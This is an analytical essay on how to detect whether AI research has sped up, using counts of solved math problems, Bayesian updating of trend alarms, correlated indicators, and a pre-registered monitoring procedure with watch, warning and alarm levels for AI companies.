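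Few indicators are this clear, and mathematics was less clear in August. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found only weak evidence of acceleration in several older lists of open problems. For example, people resolved 13 of the 100 problems on mathematician Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025. By mid-August 2026, people or AI had resolved three more, one of them only partly. At the old rate, the chance of three or more being resolved in a period that long would be more than 10%.

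Choosing the list needs more care than choosing the test. A famous solution prompts many papers that mention the problem, so a ranking that includes those papers would favour recently solved problems. An analyst can avoid this by ranking the problems using only papers published before the period. The list will also run out, since at most 68 of the 100 problems remain and they would last about a year at 32 solved every six months. An analyst therefore could not use the count to tell whether the pace had doubled again.

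### Why the count does not show faster AI research

Steady progress in AI can produce a sudden burst of solutions. Suppose an AI can solve a problem once its score on some index passes the problem's difficulty, and 32 problems have difficulties between 160 and 167. If the best AI's score rises steadily by 14 points a year, AI will solve none of these problems before the score reaches 160, and then all of them within six months.

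The count also depends on how many problems people try to solve. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and reported results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those and found special cases of another 27%. If OpenAI had posed 400 similar problems, the same model would have produced about 37 results. Interpreting such a count therefore requires knowing how many attempts failed. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not given this number when it announced its ten solutions in August.

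Mathematics also differs from AI research, which requires experiments, often on scarce and expensive hardware. METR compared several fields in its note and found large differences between them. Reports of security flaws in software had risen sharply. For OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven public measures of how efficient algorithms are. One of these, the nanoGPT speedrun, is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so it is much closer to AI research than a mathematical proof is. AI had contributed five improvements to the speedrun, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

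Companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, as METR acknowledges. Anthropic also limited how much its Fable 5 model would help develop frontier language models, which may have held back public work. The flat public record is therefore only weak evidence against faster AI research inside the companies. A burst of proofs would be likely with or without an acceleration in AI research, so the mathematics count is only weak evidence that one is happening.

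### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule makes "weak" and "strong" more precise. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true)/P(evidence if false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the analyst gives a 10% chance that AI research has recently sped up, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the mathematics count had a 90% chance of occurring with faster AI research and a 60% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises from 10% to 14%. The 90% and 60% are guesses, but the ratio could be large only if such a burst were very unlikely without faster AI research.

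The same rule applies to an alarm from a capability trend. The detector that Ho and colleagues simulated gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% under the best conditions. Assume for simplicity that it never misses a real acceleration. With a prior probability of 10%, an alarm gives

0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%

and with a false-alarm rate of 14% it gives 44%. Even in the better case, an acceleration is still slightly less likely than not.

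| Prior probability | After an alarm, 38% false-alarm rate | After an alarm, 14% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 30% | 53% | 75% |

A prior of 10% is reasonable for a change within the last six months. The ECI has shown one clear break in a little under five years, or about 0.1 breaks per half-year. But a rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and evidence that companies have begun to automate research could justify a higher prior. Analysts should publish their prior or, better, the likelihood ratio, so that readers can apply their own prior.

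The probability of an acceleration is also different from the probability that AI caused one. If the probability of an acceleration is 44%, and AI would be the main cause in 60% of such cases, the probability of an acceleration caused mainly by AI is 26%. Benchmark trends are mostly evidence of whether an acceleration happened, while staff surveys and data on AI use are mostly evidence of whether AI caused it.

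### Counting the same evidence twice

A second indicator can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If two such detectors each give false alarms 38% of the time, both will give a false alarm together only 14% of the time. When both raise an alarm, the probability of an acceleration rises from 10% to 43%.

Now suppose that the two detectors use the same benchmarks, and that in 30% of cases without an acceleration, those benchmarks have a flaw that triggers every detector that uses them. For instance, companies may have started to train for the benchmarks. In the other 70%, each detector gives a false alarm independently, just often enough to keep its overall false-alarm rate at 38%.

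| Detectors that raise an alarm | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if detectors share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 43% | 26% |
| 3 | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 93% | 27% |

If the detectors share the flaw, adding more of them cannot raise the probability above 27%. An analyst who treated five of them as independent would report near-certainty when the probability was about one in four.

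Real indicators overlap in much the same way. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version of the ECI leans more towards programming than the public one, which would make it overlap with METR's time horizon. Code volume, experiments and agent-workdays can all rise just because researchers use AI tools more, even if the tools don't help. Revenue and the price of computing power both rise when customers want more AI. Several news reports can also repeat a single finding. Lorica, Mowshowitz and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) all describe METR's estimate for Anthropic, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

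Two indicators are redundant to the extent that they go wrong together. Rising together does not make them redundant, since a real acceleration should move both. Before adding an indicator, an analyst should list what could cause it to give a false alarm and check whether the same thing would affect the indicators already in use. A benchmark trend combines well with a company's own test of algorithmic efficiency, because gaming the benchmarks or releasing models more often could distort the trend, but neither would reduce the computing power that a newer method needs for the same result.

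Lorica reports that METR looked at model performance, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The variety helps because these sources are unlikely to fail in the same way. But the surveys and interviews both depend on what staff believe, and staff who have seen the internal benchmark results may base their answers partly on them.

### A monitoring procedure

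Anyone monitoring for an acceleration should publicly register a plan before the data come in. The plan should name the measure, the baseline and its dates, the threshold, the method and its simulated false-alarm rate, and the rule for resetting the baseline. For the field as a whole, a plan could use the record score on the public ECI, with a baseline of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. It could allow a new baseline only after at least eighteen months and six frontier models at a new rate. Every plan should also list the other indicators, with a likelihood ratio for each possible result, because people who have already seen the results tend to give more weight to the evidence that suits them.

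One alarm cannot serve every purpose. A response is worth starting when the expected cost of waiting exceeds the expected cost of acting for nothing. If *p* is the probability of an acceleration, *D* the cost of responding late to a real one, and *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm, then the company should act when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *D*)

The threshold for responding is 20% when a late response would do four times as much harm as a needless one, and 80% when the reverse is true. Precautions that would do little harm if they proved needless should therefore start early, while those that would do more should wait for better evidence.

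| Level | Probability | Response | Evidence that confirms it | Evidence that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 20% | Recheck the benchmarks, score unreleased models every month | The next two frontier models fit the faster trend | Both fit the old trend, or a fault in the measure explains the bend |
| Warning | 50% | Show outside reviewers data on staffing, computing power and AI use, and prepare stronger security | An indicator with different errors also speeds up | That indicator stays on trend although it could have detected the change |
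| Alarm | 80% | Take the precautions promised for an acceleration | Later models keep moving away from the old trend | A year of progress near the baseline rate, which outside reviewers confirm |

The percentages and time limits in the table are judgements, and each company or government should set its own based on its estimate of the costs.

The method itself can also have more than one alarm level. In the earlier example of Page's cumulative sum, the lower level detected a doubling about seven months sooner than the higher one but gave six times as many false alarms. A company could use the lower level to start a watch and the higher one as evidence for a full alarm. The less demanding measures would then start sooner, without making the more demanding ones any more likely to start by mistake.

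Suppose an ECI detector with a 38% false-alarm rate raises an alarm. The probability of an acceleration rises from 10% to 23%, so a watch begins. If the next two frontier models' scores are three times as likely on the faster trend as on the old one, the probability rises to 47%, just short of a warning. If a test of algorithmic efficiency then gives a result that is four times as likely with an acceleration as without one, the probability reaches 78%. If the two models' scores had instead been four times as likely on the old trend, the probability would have fallen from 23% to 7% and the watch would have ended. Each step should use only new scores, because running the detector again on the old ones would count them twice.

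An alarm should never lapse just because no new data have arrived, since a company could then end it by not releasing a model. If nothing has confirmed or cancelled the alarm within, say, nine months, outside reviewers should decide whether to keep it.

Companies have published many of the figures this procedure needs but have not committed to acting on them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its research metrics would trigger limits. They suggest instead that auditors ask researchers to explain their AI-assisted work without AI's help, and that the work stop if the researchers cannot. This would protect human oversight even if nobody could agree on how fast progress was. It has not been tried at a frontier company, and it would not detect an acceleration in work that researchers understand well.

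Bodkin and colleagues also quote one of 25 surveyed researchers, who doubted that precise thresholds could work because the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. This is a good reason not to base the final decision on a formula alone, and a company could also learn to stay just below any fixed number. But a vague threshold lets the company decide whether it was crossed after seeing the results. Registered numbers work better as a commitment to investigate. Reviewers could then raise or lower the level of concern if they publish their reasons.

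The registration should specify what each response is meant to slow down, because companies can shift resources to get around a narrow restriction. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of that drop was offset by more work on other models. The restriction may have been enough to contain the risk from Astra itself, but it would have needed to cover the other models too if the aim had been to slow AI research as a whole.
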